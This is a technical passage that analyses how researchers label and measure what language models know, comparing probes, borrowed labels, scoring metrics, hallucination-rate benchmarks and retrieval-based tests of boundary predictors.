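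A probe can't independently confirm the labels it was trained on, because it can learn the grader's mistakes, and a test graded the same way won't reveal them. The probe in KA2L has a similar problem because it is trained on agreement between a model's answers. If the model always answers a question with "Belmopan", the probe learns to label that question as known, even if the answer is wrong.

Errors caused by unlucky samples are different, because nothing in the question or the activations indicates which labels are affected. If a probe's confident prediction contradicts a label, the label may be one of these errors and is worth checking with fresh samples or a human grader, since the probe alone can't show whether it is wrong. GeoDe, described earlier, uses a probe to discard the questions that are hardest to classify.

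### Labels from another model

Labels made for one model can be reused for another without new labelling. When Aijaz and colleagues used one model's unknown facts to predict those of a model from a different family, 76–99% of the predictions were right. They also measured overlap by dividing the number of facts in both models' sets by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.75–0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16–0.61 for known facts.

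Much of this difference follows from the size of the sets. If two models each fail on a random 90% of facts, 81% of all facts will be unknown to both and 99% to at least one, giving an overlap of 0.82. Their known sets will overlap by only 0.01/0.19, or 0.05. The real models' known sets overlapped 5 to 12 times as much as expected by chance, but their unknown sets overlapped only 1.1 to 1.6 times as much. Similarly, the borrowed predictions were only 4 to 22 percentage points more accurate than calling every fact unknown.

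The models still differ a good deal in what they know. When Aijaz and colleagues labelled the same model twice, its known sets overlapped by 0.87, well above the 0.61 for the closest pair of models from different families. It is therefore unsafe to use one model's "known" labels for another. Aijaz and colleagues point out that the shared grader may exaggerate how far the unknown sets overlap, because it marks every model wrong when the reference answer lacks the right alias.

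Cheng and colleagues got worse results from borrowed labels. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat to refuse unknown questions from TriviaQA, using labels made from its own answers or from those of two other models with 7 billion parameters. The test labels always came from Llama-2's own answers:

| Source of training labels | Known questions refused | Unknown questions refused | Truthful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
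| Llama-2 | 43% | 84% | 74.8% |
| Mistral | 61% | 92% | 69.0% |
| Baichuan2 | 81% | 97% | 61.9% |

Cheng and colleagues noted that the borrowed sets contained many "I don't know" examples, which made the model refuse more often. This seems to explain most of the loss. With its own labels, the model's ratio of refusals to answers was 5.3 on unknown questions and 0.75 on known ones, a 7.1-fold difference. The difference was 7.4-fold with Mistral's labels and 6.7-fold with Baichuan2's. By this measure, the model learned to separate known from unknown questions about equally well from all three sets, but the borrowed labels made it far too cautious.

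A developer might therefore get better results by lowering the threshold for "known" in the borrowed labels until the share of unknowns matches the target model's. Sampling the target model's answers to a few hundred questions would be enough to estimate that share.

### Why borrowed labels help in some studies and not others

Chen and colleagues had more success using one model's labels for another. They used the predictors trained on the answers of a small model, Qwen-VL-7B, to decide when larger models should search. On a mixed set of questions, Qwen-VL-Max scored 46.5 without searching and 49.3 when it always searched. With the small model's soft predictor, it scored 51.1 and searched for 49% of the questions.

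This test measures the quality of the final answers, so it doesn't show that the two models have the same boundary. The predictor may have learned mainly which types of question need a search. It recommended one for 84% of a set of Chinese questions, many of which had rapidly changing answers or needed several steps, and for none of the image captions. A large model also needs outside information for recent events but not to describe a picture.

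Borrowing another model's predictor worked badly on MMMU, a set of college-level questions. Qwen-VL-7B scored only 20, and its hard predictor predicted that 97% of the questions needed a search. Qwen-VL-Max scored 51 without searching, but following these predictions lowered its score to 41. GPT-4o's score hardly changed. The results also depend on which model's answers the predictor was trained on. On the mixed set, neither predictor trained on DeepSeek-VL's answers did better for Qwen-VL-Max than always searching.

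*KBM* has the same difficulty with text. Zhang and colleagues used the predictor trained on Qwen2-7B's accuracy to decide when two larger models should search. Its only input is the question, so it sent the same 57% of WebQA questions to the search engine for both models. Without searching, Qwen2-72B got 83.7% right and Llama3-70B got 48.7%. The predictor therefore sent at least 41% of all the questions to the search engine when Qwen2-72B could have answered them without it. It sent too few for Llama3-70B, which scored 77.9% with the predictor and 90.9% when it always searched.

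These results fit together once the share of unknown questions is taken into account. Suppose a donor's labels flag 90% of the questions that the target model can't answer, but also 40% of those it can:

| Share unknown to the target model | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 95% |
| 55% | 73% |
| 10% | 20% |

The donor is equally good at telling known questions from unknown ones in every row. On obscure facts from Arabic Wikipedia, where most answers are unknown to every model, its flags are nearly always right. TriviaQA is close to the middle row, where more than a quarter of the flags would be wrong, because 55% of Cheng and colleagues' test questions were unknown to Llama-2. The last row is similar to what happens when a strong model answers common questions, and four out of five flags would be wrong.

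The reliability of borrowed labels also depends on which model supplies them. Aijaz and colleagues found that 98% of the facts unknown to Gemma-4-31B were also unknown to the 12-billion-parameter version, compared with about 88% of all facts. Unknown labels from a larger model are therefore fairly safe to reuse for a smaller model in the same family. The same figures imply that if the smaller model supplied the labels, about 9% of its unknown labels would be wrong for the larger one.

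### Sampling in stages

When reference answers are available, a single sampled answer is a better first check than another model's label, because it comes from the model whose knowledge is being labelled. Aijaz and colleagues found that when the first answer was wrong, the label based on all eight answers was "unknown" 91–97% of the time. Labelling every fact "unknown" would have been right 71–88% of the time.

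This is the basis of their plan, described earlier, to sample further only when the first answer is correct. If the tester then brings the total to eight, and a share s of first answers is correct, the average number of answers per question is 1 + 7s. The saving depends heavily on s:

| First answers correct | Average answers per question | Saving compared with eight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 4.7 times |
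| 30% | 3.1 | 2.6 times |
| 70% | 5.9 | 1.4 times |

Aijaz and colleagues estimate the saving at two to three times for models that reason before answering. These models know more of the facts, so more questions go on to the second stage, but sampling them also takes the most compute.

A tester can lose fewer partly known questions by drawing two answers first and continuing if either is correct. For Toledo District, this reduces the risk of an "unknown" label from one in three to one in nine. The extra answer is worthwhile for a study of partly known facts, but probably unnecessary for a developer who only wants a list of questions the model should refuse.

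A tester can check any of these shortcuts by taking a random sample of the "unknown" labels it produces, drawing the full number of answers for each, and counting how many labels change. If 5% change, a sample of 400 gives the error rate to within about two percentage points. This takes at most 3,200 answers, compared with about 12.7 million per model for the full labelling by Aijaz and colleagues.

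## Scoring a predicted boundary against the labels

A tester can score a boundary predictor by comparing its output with the labels in a test set. The score depends on how good the predictor is, but also on the measure, the noise in the labels and the mix of questions. Studies that differ in these respects can reach opposite conclusions about whether models know what they know.

### What each measure asks

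Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. The model answers half of them correctly 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, and the tester labels each question from a single answer. One predictor knows these success rates exactly, so it outputs 0.9 for the first half and 0.3 for the second. On average, the labels will be:

| Prediction | Labelled known | Labelled unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 450 | 50 |
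| 0.3 | 150 | 350 |

If a system lets the model answer when the prediction is above 0.5 and makes it refuse otherwise, the tester can calculate:

| Measure | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What share of the decisions match the labels? | 800/1,000 = 80% |
| Precision | What share of the refused questions are unknown? | 350/500 = 70% |
| Recall | What share of the unknown questions does the system refuse? | 350/400 = 87.5% |
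| Wrongful answers | What share of the unknown questions does the model answer? | 50/400 = 12.5% |
| Wrongful refusals | What share of the known questions does the system refuse? | 150/600 = 25% |

The last two rates, overconfidence and excessive caution, are worth reporting separately because a wrong answer and a needless refusal do different kinds of harm. Kale and Nadadur, who tested models on tasks the models had written themselves, combined the rates into one score by dividing the difference between them by the larger one. A model that is never too cautious therefore scores 1 even if it is rarely overconfident. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 1 on tasks at the limits of their abilities, although GPT-4o's verdicts were consistent 88% of the time and Claude's only 65%.

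The other common measures don't need a threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the AUC described earlier, with each tie counted as half. In the example, 75% of the known questions have the higher prediction and 87.5% of the unknown ones have the lower, so a known question outranks an unknown one 0.75 × 0.875 = 65.6% of the time. The two tie another 31.3% of the time, and adding half of that gives an AUROC of 0.81.

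If the predictor predicts a question's success rate p exactly, its expected Brier score (the average squared error) is p(1 − p). This is 0.09 for the first half of the questions and 0.21 for the second, an average of 0.15.

Calibration error is the average gap between prediction and accuracy described earlier. Kadavath and colleagues calculate it from ten equal-sized groups of questions with similar predictions. The exact predictor has a calibration error of zero, apart from chance variation in the labels.

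Two other predictors show how these measures differ:

| Predictions | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 (exact) | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 (exaggerated) | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 for every question | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0 |

AUROC is the same for the exact predictor and the exaggerated one because both rank the questions in the same order. The exact predictor also has the same calibration error as the constant one, which is useless for choosing which questions to refuse.

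### Why perfect predictions score only 0.81

The exact predictor already gives the correct success rate for every question. It loses points because 50 of the easier questions happened to get a wrong answer and 150 of the harder ones happened to get a right one. Nobody can predict these outcomes from the question, so the highest achievable score against one-answer labels is always less than perfect. For accuracy, the maximum here is 80%.

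If the label is the fraction of n sampled answers that are correct, and the prediction is q, the expected squared error is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n.

The first term is the predictor's own error and the second is noise in the label. For the exact predictor, the first term is zero, so its error falls from 0.15 with one answer to 0.15/30 = 0.005 with 30. For the predictor that always outputs 0.6, the first term is 0.09, so its error falls from 0.24 to 0.095. The gap is 0.09 in both cases, but the exact predictor's error is 63% of the other's with one answer and 5% with 30.

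We can estimate how much of a Brier score comes from noise by sampling more than one answer to each question. Two answers to the same question get different grades with probability 2p(1 − p), so we can estimate the lowest possible score as half the share of questions on which the two grades differ. In the example, the grades would differ on about 300 of the 1,000 questions, which gives 0.15. For a single question with k correct answers out of n, the estimate is k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)). For Toledo District, with 20 correct out of 30, it is 0.23.

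To estimate the ceiling on AUROC, the tester can use one answer as the label and the fraction correct among the other answers as the prediction. Including the label answer in that fraction would make it partly predict itself. In the example, this method gives 0.81 with 30 other answers and 0.69 with only one. It understates the ceiling when there are few answers because they give a poor estimate of the success rate. Neither estimate detects a grader that makes the same mistake every time, because that produces no disagreement.

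If the tester labels each question by whether at least half of 30 answers are correct, the exact predictor's AUROC rises to 0.99. The P(IK) predictors described earlier used labels of roughly this kind, so chance in sampling explains little of why their AUROC on trivia was only 0.86, except on questions with success rates near 0.5. However, these labels record whether the model is usually right, and a user may care more about whether the next answer will be right. The exaggerated predictor also scores better than the exact one on these labels, with a Brier score of 0.01 rather than 0.05.

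Leaving out difficult cases, as Aijaz and colleagues did when they tested their probes, has a similar effect. In the example, keeping only the questions that the model answered correctly at least six times out of eight, or never, would discard almost half of them, and the exact predictor would score 0.99 on the rest. The probes' AUROC of 0.89–0.95 therefore can't be compared with one from a test that includes every question.

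### When a constant answer is 90% accurate

If 90% of the questions in a test are unknown, a predictor that always outputs "unknown" has 90% accuracy, 90% precision and 100% recall. A constant prediction of 0.1 has a Brier score of 0.09, which is better than the 0.15 for perfect predictions in the example. Its AUROC is 0.5, which correctly shows that it can't distinguish known questions from unknown ones.

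Such lopsided tests are common. Between 67% and 93% of the facts that Aijaz and colleagues labelled were unknown, depending on the model and language. Kadavath and colleagues call their Brier scores on mathematical word problems somewhat misleading, because the model got most of the problems wrong and the predictor gave them low probabilities.

The same problem affects models' verdicts on their own answers. In *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to judge answers it had already given. On TriviaQA, its verdicts were right 77% of the time, but calling every answer correct would have been right 76% of the time. On a set of Google searches, its verdicts were right 39% of the time, while calling every answer wrong would have been right 65% of the time. GPT-4 accepted over 90% of its answers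 on both sets, so most of the drop from 77% to 39% comes from the harder questions and is little evidence of a change in its judgement.

A tester can avoid being misled by reporting what a constant prediction would score on the same questions. Reporting the rates of wrongful answers and wrongful refusals also helps, because these rates, unlike precision, stay the same when more unknown questions of the same kind are added (see the earlier calculation for a probe).

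### Recognising the kind of question

A predictor can do well without any information about the particular model. Suppose the 1,000 questions come from two datasets, 500 from each. The model always answers 90% of the first set correctly and never answers the other 10% correctly. For the second set, these shares are 30% and 70%. A predictor that uses only the question's dataset outputs 0.9 or 0.3 and gets an AUROC of 0.81, a Brier score of 0.15 and a calibration error of zero.

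These scores are the same as the perfect predictor's in the first example, but here a better predictor could score 1.0. We can't tell the two situations apart using one-answer labels, but we could with a second answer to each question. The two answers would differ on 30% of questions in the first example and on none in this one.

Real datasets can differ so much in their share of unknown questions that a predictor scores well just by detecting which dataset a question came from. Under the strict rule that Cheng and colleagues used, 55% of their TriviaQA questions were unknown, as were all their questions about invented organisms. In a test with equal numbers of both, a predictor that only detected the invented names would have an AUROC of 0.82. Scoring each dataset separately exposes this, because the same predictor would score 0.5 on TriviaQA alone. Scoring each topic separately likewise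 exposes predictors that only detect the topic.

Another control is to test how well the suspected cue predicts the labels by itself, as Aijaz and colleagues did for question length and page popularity. They also compared facts whose questions matched in length, which lowered the AUROC for Gemma-4-31B from 0.89 to 0.83, so length probably contributed a little. Two of their other controls are less informative about shortcuts. Training on shuffled labels checks for overfitting. Reading the activations before the model's first layer gave about 0.5, but the last token of a chat prompt is normally the same for every question, so that score was almost guaranteed. The controls they list don't include topic, although the facts span 13 subject areas.

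A stricter control asks whether another model could make the same predictions. Kadavath and colleagues trained each of the two models in their earlier comparison to predict both its own success rates and the other's:

| Starting model | AUROC on model A's labels | AUROC on model B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

Model B predicted model A's results as well as A did, but A scored 0.026 lower than B at predicting B's results. A different model with enough labelled examples could therefore get most of the score, and only the 0.026 difference suggests that a model has an advantage in predicting itself.

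"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also reports a test that kept the question the same and changed the prompt. The question asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The predictor gave the model an 18% chance of answering correctly, and 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about Idaho's rodeo hall of fame. The question's topic alone can't explain that increase, but noticing a relevant article in the prompt may be easier than detecting a fact stored in the model's parameters.

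Shortcuts are fine if the aim is only to decide when to search. Lv, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Whether LLMs Know If They Know*, use them deliberately. They show the model 20 similar questions with labels from its past answers, and in one version of the prompt they tell it to reply "false" to questions containing words such as "latest". The method's success would not be evidence of self-knowledge, however, and the cues may fail on new kinds of question.

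### Overconfident when prompted, discerning after training

Two often-cited studies seem to disagree about models' self-knowledge. Ren and colleagues concluded that models can't accurately perceive their knowledge boundaries and tend to be overconfident, while Cheng and colleagues concluded that a trained model can largely tell what it knows. Both tested the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on TriviaQA and on Google searches, so their results can be compared quite closely.

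Ren and colleagues asked each of 500 questions per dataset with two separate prompts. The first asked the model to give a short answer if it could and to reply "Unknown" if it couldn't. The second simply asked for an answer, and they labelled the question by whether that answer exactly matched the reference. Cheng and colleagues, with their ten-out-of-ten rule, tested the model both with a single prompt that invited refusals and after fine-tuning. The refusal rates for Llama 2, calculated from the published figures, are:

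| Questions refused | Ren et al., prompt only | Cheng et al., prompt only | Cheng et al., fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, TriviaQA | 7% | 54% | 84% |
| Unknown, Google searches | 8% | 55% | 72% |
| Known, TriviaQA | 2% | not given | 43% |

Much of the gap exists before any training. The labels probably don't explain it, since Cheng and colleagues' unknown questions include many that the model usually gets right, which should make refusals rarer. The more likely causes are the wording of the prompt and the method of detecting refusals. Ren and colleagues limited replies to 20 tokens and searched them for phrases such as "unknown" and "no answer". This search could have missed a polite refusal that was cut off before such a phrase or that used other words.

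The studies also measure different things. Ren and colleagues infer overconfidence mainly from how rarely models give up compared with how often they are wrong. This shows whether a model refuses the right number of questions, but not whether it refuses the right ones:

| Model and questions | Gave up | Wrong when made to answer | Right on questions it gave up on | Right on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
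| GPT-4, Google searches | 15% | 65% | 9% | 39% |
| ChatGPT, HotpotQA | 78% | 79% | 18% | 31% |

GPT-4 gave up on far too few questions, but it chose them well. ChatGPT gave up on about the right number of HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, but chose them less accurately. The claim of overconfidence therefore fits GPT-4's results much better than ChatGPT's on HotpotQA. Exact-match grading also exaggerates overconfidence because it rejects correct answers given in a different form. On the Google searches, GPT-4 scored 35% by exact match and 49% by word overlap.

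Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuned model has the opposite fault, since it refuses 43% of the known questions. It still scores 74.8% overall on TriviaQA, well above the 55.0% it would get by refusing every question, so training did more than make it cautious.

Different labels would complicate the comparison even if the two models behaved identically. In the worked example, the system answers the easier half of the questions and refuses the harder half. The two labelling rules would score that same behaviour as follows:

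| | One correct answer | Ten correct out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Questions labelled known | 600 | 174 |
| Known questions refused | 25% | 0% |
| Unknown questions answered | 12.5% | 39% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 67% |

The strict rule makes the system look reckless, because it counts most questions with a 90% success rate as unknown.

The two conclusions are therefore compatible. A prompted model can have useful information about which questions it will get wrong and still answer too many of them, and training can change the point at which it refuses. It is unclear how much the training also improved the model's ability to rank questions, because neither study's main results include an AUROC or another measure that doesn't depend on that point.

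### Replacing "true" and "false"

The words a model must use for its verdict can also move that point. Lv and colleagues built a test of 6,000 TriviaQA questions, half of which the model had answered correctly, and asked it to predict whether it could answer each one. In one version it had to reply "true" or "false", and in another the meaningless fragments "ore" or "ile". In a third it replied freely, and another model sorted the replies. Because the test is half known and half unknown, the last two columns follow from the first two, allowing for rounding:

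| Form of reply | Predicted "can answer" | Accuracy | Known questions accepted | Unknown questions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "true" or "false" | 97% | 51% | 98% | 96% |
| "ore" or "ile" | 67% | 54% | 71% | 63% |
| Free reply | 63% | 55% | 68% | 58% |

When the words "true" and "false" were replaced with "ore" and "ile", the model accepted a third fewer unknown questions but also began to reject many questions it could answer. Accuracy hardly changed because these two effects almost cancel in a balanced test. If 90% of the questions were unknown, the same behaviour would raise accuracy from 13% to 40%. A researcher could mistake that for a large improvement in self-knowledge.

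The preference also varies between models. Lv and colleagues found that one size of Llama 2 chose "true" more than 95% of the time and another chose "false" more than 75% of the time, although the paper is inconsistent about which size did which. Accuracy stayed between 47% and 58% across all the label words, including "yes" and "no", "1" and "2", and "true" and "false" with their meanings swapped.

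They conclude that models are inherently bad at judging their own knowledge. The evidence for two 2023 models is fairly strong, because accuracy stayed low even when the replies were reasonably balanced. But a yes-or-no verdict discards information. In the logic test described earlier, a model that always answered "yes" had output scores that ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 89% of the time. Reporting the AUROC of the scores for "true" and "false" would have shown whether these models' scores also contained information that their verdicts missed.

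Some public tests now check for this kind of instability. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, includes a test called AA-Symmetry in its index of decision-making. It measures whether a model's decision stays the same when the tester moves or rewords the options, or negates the question.

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

The same firm runs one of the best-known public tests of whether models admit ignorance. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics such as law, health and software. The prompt, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), invites the model to admit when it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". At the test's release in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial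 Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

The test reports accuracy as the share of all questions answered correctly. Its hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals).

This is the rate of wrongful answers, with "unknown" meaning any question the model didn't get right on this attempt. A net score also adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. If the model in the worked example followed three different policies, it would score:

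| Policy | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60% | 100% | 20 |
| Answers only the easier half | 45% | 9% | 40 |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. A model that answers every question has a hallucination rate of 100% unless it makes no mistakes, and a model that answers none has a rate of zero.

The hallucination rate is hard to interpret without the accuracy. In late 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, was close behind at 8%. In an earlier version of the ranking, Artificial Analysis listed a model with a billion parameters first, at 1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy (79%) and net score (67). These figures imply that it answered 12% of all questions wrongly, so its hallucination rate was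 about 57%. A model with an accuracy of 20% and a hallucination rate of 15% would also answer 12% of questions wrongly, but it would answer far fewer correctly.

The rate is more useful for comparing models with similar accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that the newer model declines to answer more often when it would otherwise be wrong.

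The questions also change. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the public questions and those that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Most models' net scores fell as a result. Removing a question that a model always answers correctly lowers the model's accuracy but leaves its hallucination rate unchanged, because that rate doesn't count correct answers.

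The current version asks each of its 3,000 questions once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. This is enough to measure averages. For Claude Fable 5.2, random variation can shift the accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points either way, and the hallucination rate by about 4, because that rate depends on only the 630 or so questions the model didn't get right. As models become more accurate, there are fewer of these questions and the hallucination rate becomes noisier.

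We learn much less about a particular question from one graded answer. If a model declined to name the capital of Toledo District, the refusal would count in its favour, even if the model would have been right two times in three. The test can't measure how often a model refuses questions it would have answered correctly, because nobody sees the withheld answers. Ren and colleagues could calculate this rate because they asked every question a second time with a prompt that pressed for an answer.

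Asking more than twice would also separate lucky answers from reliable ones. Artificial Analysis already repeats questions in tests with few items. Its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), which compares companies that host the same models, raised the number of repeats for one set of questions from 10 to 25. The average 95% interval narrowed from ±4.7 points to ±2.6. The extra repeats alone would narrow it to about ±3.0, and corrections to the answers and a new grader may account for the rest.

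Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models answer an easy question correctly on every repeated attempt. The best model scored 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). This is a much harder standard than a single correct answer. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time gets ten answers in a row right only 35% of the time.

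## Testing a predicted boundary by what retrieval adds

Because the labels for a knowledge boundary are hard to verify, some researchers test predictors without them. They let the predictor decide when the model should search for documents, then check whether the final answers improve. The test still needs reference answers and a grader, but it measures answer quality, which developers care about directly. It is weaker evidence of what the model knows, because documents don't always supply a missing answer and sometimes lead the model to get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly without them.

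### Never, always or only when needed

The tester runs the same questions three times: without documents, with documents for every question, and with documents only where the predictor outputs "unknown". If the predictor is good, the model should score about as well in the third run as in the second, or better, with fewer searches.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without documents. Retrieval corrects 20 of the 40 wrong answers but spoils 10 of the 60 right ones, so always retrieving gives 70 correct answers. If a predictor flags exactly the 40 questions the model gets wrong, and only flagged questions trigger retrieval, the total rises to 80 because the 60 right answers are kept. But 20 of those 40 searches don't correct the answer. A predictor that flagged only the 20 questions that retrieval fixes would also give 80 correct answers, with half as many searches.

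The model answers many questions correctly only some of the time. Its success rate on the question about Toledo District is 0.67, so the question counts as unknown with a threshold of 0.9. The rate may rise to nearly 1 if the search finds a page about southern Belize, but it may fall if the search finds pages about Toledo in Spain.

### Why a missing fact isn't always worth a search

Zhang and colleagues looked at these effects when they designed KBM. They sampled 30 answers to each question with and without ten Google search results. They called retrieval beneficial if it raised the success rate, neutral if it made no difference and harmful if it lowered the rate. On WebQA, beneficial cases were most common where the success rate without documents was below 0.8, while neutral and harmful cases peaked between 0.8 and 1. A rate of 0.8 can rise by only 0.2 but can fall by 0.8, so searching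 is not worth the risk for questions the model usually gets right.

These categories are noisy for partly known questions. If the model got 20 of 30 answers about Toledo District right without documents and 21 of 30 with them, retrieval would count as beneficial. But two sets of 30 answers, both drawn without documents, would have different numbers of correct answers about nine times in ten.

The same documents can improve one model's answers and worsen another's. In the study by Ren and colleagues, passages from a search system raised Llama 2's exact-match score on TriviaQA from 48.8% to 58.6%, but lowered GPT-4's from 75.8% to 69.0%. The researchers read answers that retrieval had made wrong and found that the models had often copied the wrong content from the passages.

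Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, therefore use two labels for each question. One is an ordinary hard label based on sampled answers. For the other, GPT-4o judges whether the retrieved passages contain or imply the answer. With three Wikipedia passages per question, the test questions for Llama-2-7B divide as follows:

| Who has the answer? | Google searches | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
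|---|---|---|---|
| Model and passages | 204 | 2,225 | 202 |
| Model only | 40 | 1,109 | 76 |
| Passages only | 2,125 | 4,391 | 882 |
| Neither | 1,241 | 3,588 | 872 |

A perfect boundary predictor would search for every question in the bottom two rows. Searching would be pointless for 37% of them on the Google searches, 45% on TriviaQA and 50% on WebQuestions, because the passages don't have the answer either. Sun and colleagues train models to say "I don't know" to these questions, which a single known-or-unknown label can't pick out. When Llama-2-7B was given the passages for the questions in the "passages only" row, it answered only half of them correctly, even though those passages contained the answer.

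A predictor can also be informative where retrieval is nearly useless. *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested a model on mathematics problems, where retrieval corrected only 2.5% of the wrong answers. The model was still most accurate on the problems for which it chose not to search. Its choices reflected whether it could solve a problem, but they would score low on a test based on what retrieval adds.

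Uncertainty is still a reasonable first guide to when to search. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) sorted questions by the model's uncertainty and by the effect of retrieval. It found few cases where the model was confident but wrong and retrieval would have corrected the answer. Most of the answers that retrieval changed, for better or worse, were ones the model was unsure about.

### Hard and soft predictors for questions about pictures

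Chen and colleagues used the retrieval test to compare hard and soft labels. Their labels come from the 30 answers per question described earlier, which they sampled from Qwen-VL-7B and DeepSeek-VL-7B. Qwen-Max, a text model, scored each answer from 1 to 5, and they averaged the scores.

The hard predictor learns to reply "False", meaning that no search is needed, if the average reaches a threshold, and "True" if it doesn't. Training minimises

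−Σ log P(target reply | question),

where the sum runs over the training questions.

The soft predictor learns to write a number from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning that a search is necessary. Its target is 6 − s, where s is the average score. Suppose the Toledo District question came with a photograph, and 20 answers scored 5 while ten scored 1. The average would be 3.67 and the target 2.33. The training objective has the same form as the hard one, with the written number as the target reply. Unlike the cross-entropy with soft labels described earlier, this loss depends on the probability of the right digits and ignores how far off the wrong ones are. If the target is 2.3, writing 4.3 is no worse an error than writing 2.4. Chen and colleagues report results for the search threshold that gave the fewest searches.

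They fine-tuned each model to predict its own boundary and tested it on six sets of questions, counting the Chinese and English parts of Dyn-VQA separately. Life VQA has everyday questions that current models answer badly, and Private VQA covers subjects such as animals, plants and buildings. Dyn-VQA includes questions about changing facts and questions that take several steps. NoCaps has images to caption, and Visual7W has questions about what a picture shows. A seventh set mixes 100 questions from each of the six and is meant to resemble real use.

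Qwen-Max also graded the answers on the mixed set. The scores below are out of 100, with the share of questions searched in brackets.

| Policy | Qwen-VL | DeepSeek-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 34.44 | 35.07 |
| Always retrieve | 38.60 | 45.37 |
| Hard predictor | 39.59 (77%) | 39.38 (25%) |
| Soft predictor | 39.93 (49%) | 42.46 (55%) |
| Predictor trained on human labels | 38.29 (38%) | 45.63 (75%) |

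With Qwen-VL, both predictors beat constant retrieval, and the soft one used about half the searches. But this result depends on the grader. By token accuracy, which counts matching words and pieces of words, the soft predictor scored 30.98, below the 32.39 for constant retrieval, while the hard predictor stayed slightly ahead at 32.73.

With DeepSeek-VL, the soft predictor searched more than the hard one, and both did worse than constant retrieval. The predictor trained on human labels did best. This may be because the annotators judged whether retrieval would help, which is what the test measures, while the sampled labels were based on whether the model can answer alone. Alternatively, retrieval may help DeepSeek-VL so much that its scores rise with the number of searches.

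### Searching at random

To separate the choice of questions from the number of searches, we can compare each predictor with random searching at the same rate. If a model scores N without retrieval and A with constant retrieval, then searching for a random share r of the questions gives an expected score of

N + r(A − N).

Chen and colleagues don't make this comparison, so the calculations here are the author's own, from their published scores. For Qwen-VL's soft predictor on the mixed set, random searching would score 34.44 + 0.4933 × (38.60 − 34.44) = 36.49. The predictor scored 39.93, which is 3.4 points better. On the separate sets, however, the advantage almost disappears:

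| Test set | Never | Always | Soft: searched | Soft minus random | Hard: searched | Hard minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life VQA | 30.00 | 40.70 | 62% | +0.2 | 97% | +0.3 |
| Private VQA | 22.90 | 24.35 | 68% | −1.0 | 99% | +0.2 |
| Dyn-VQA, Chinese | 19.16 | 38.95 | 84% | +0.7 | 96% | −0.2 |
| Dyn-VQA, English | 21.60 | 34.93 | 76% | +0.3 | 90% | −0.3 |
| NoCaps | 50.13 | 30.37 | 0% | 0.0 | 38% | 0.0 |
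| Visual7W | 54.48 | 52.04 | 3% | −0.1 | 35% | −0.7 |
| Mixed | 34.44 | 38.60 | 49% | +3.4 | 77% | +2.0 |

On NoCaps, the hard predictor searched for 38% of the captions, although retrieval lowers the score there by almost 20 points. It did no better than choosing the same number of captions at random.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, use the same kind of baseline and show what a predictor has to get right to beat it. Let the average change from retrieval be D for all questions and D* for the ones the predictor chooses. The predictor scores N + rD* and random searching scores N + rD, so the advantage is

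r(D* − D).

A predictor therefore beats random searching only if the questions it chooses gain more from retrieval than the average question. On Chen and colleagues' mixed set, the questions the soft predictor chose gained an average of 11.1 points from retrieval, compared with 4.2 for all questions. Retrieval would have lowered the average score on the questions the predictor skipped by 2.6 points.

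### Gaps in knowledge or kinds of question?

The soft predictor's good choices fit the earlier suggestion that it mainly learned which types of question need a search. It searched for 62–84% of the questions in the four sets where retrieval helps, and for almost none in the other two. To check whether it did anything more, we can suppose that it searched at the same rates but chose questions at random within each set. The average score over the six full sets would then be 38.8, the same as the predictor's actual average.

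A simpler rule, always searching in the first four sets and never in the last two, would average 40.6, higher than the hard predictor (38.6) and constant retrieval (36.9). This rule requires no information about what Qwen-VL knows, only the ability to distinguish requests for captions from questions about changing facts.

The training data makes this kind of shortcut easy to learn. Nearly two thirds of the questions came from InfoSeek, a dataset that requires outside facts, and Qwen-VL's answers to them averaged 1.82 out of 5. Most of the rest came from VQAv2.0, whose questions are about what a picture shows, and its answers to those averaged 4.27.

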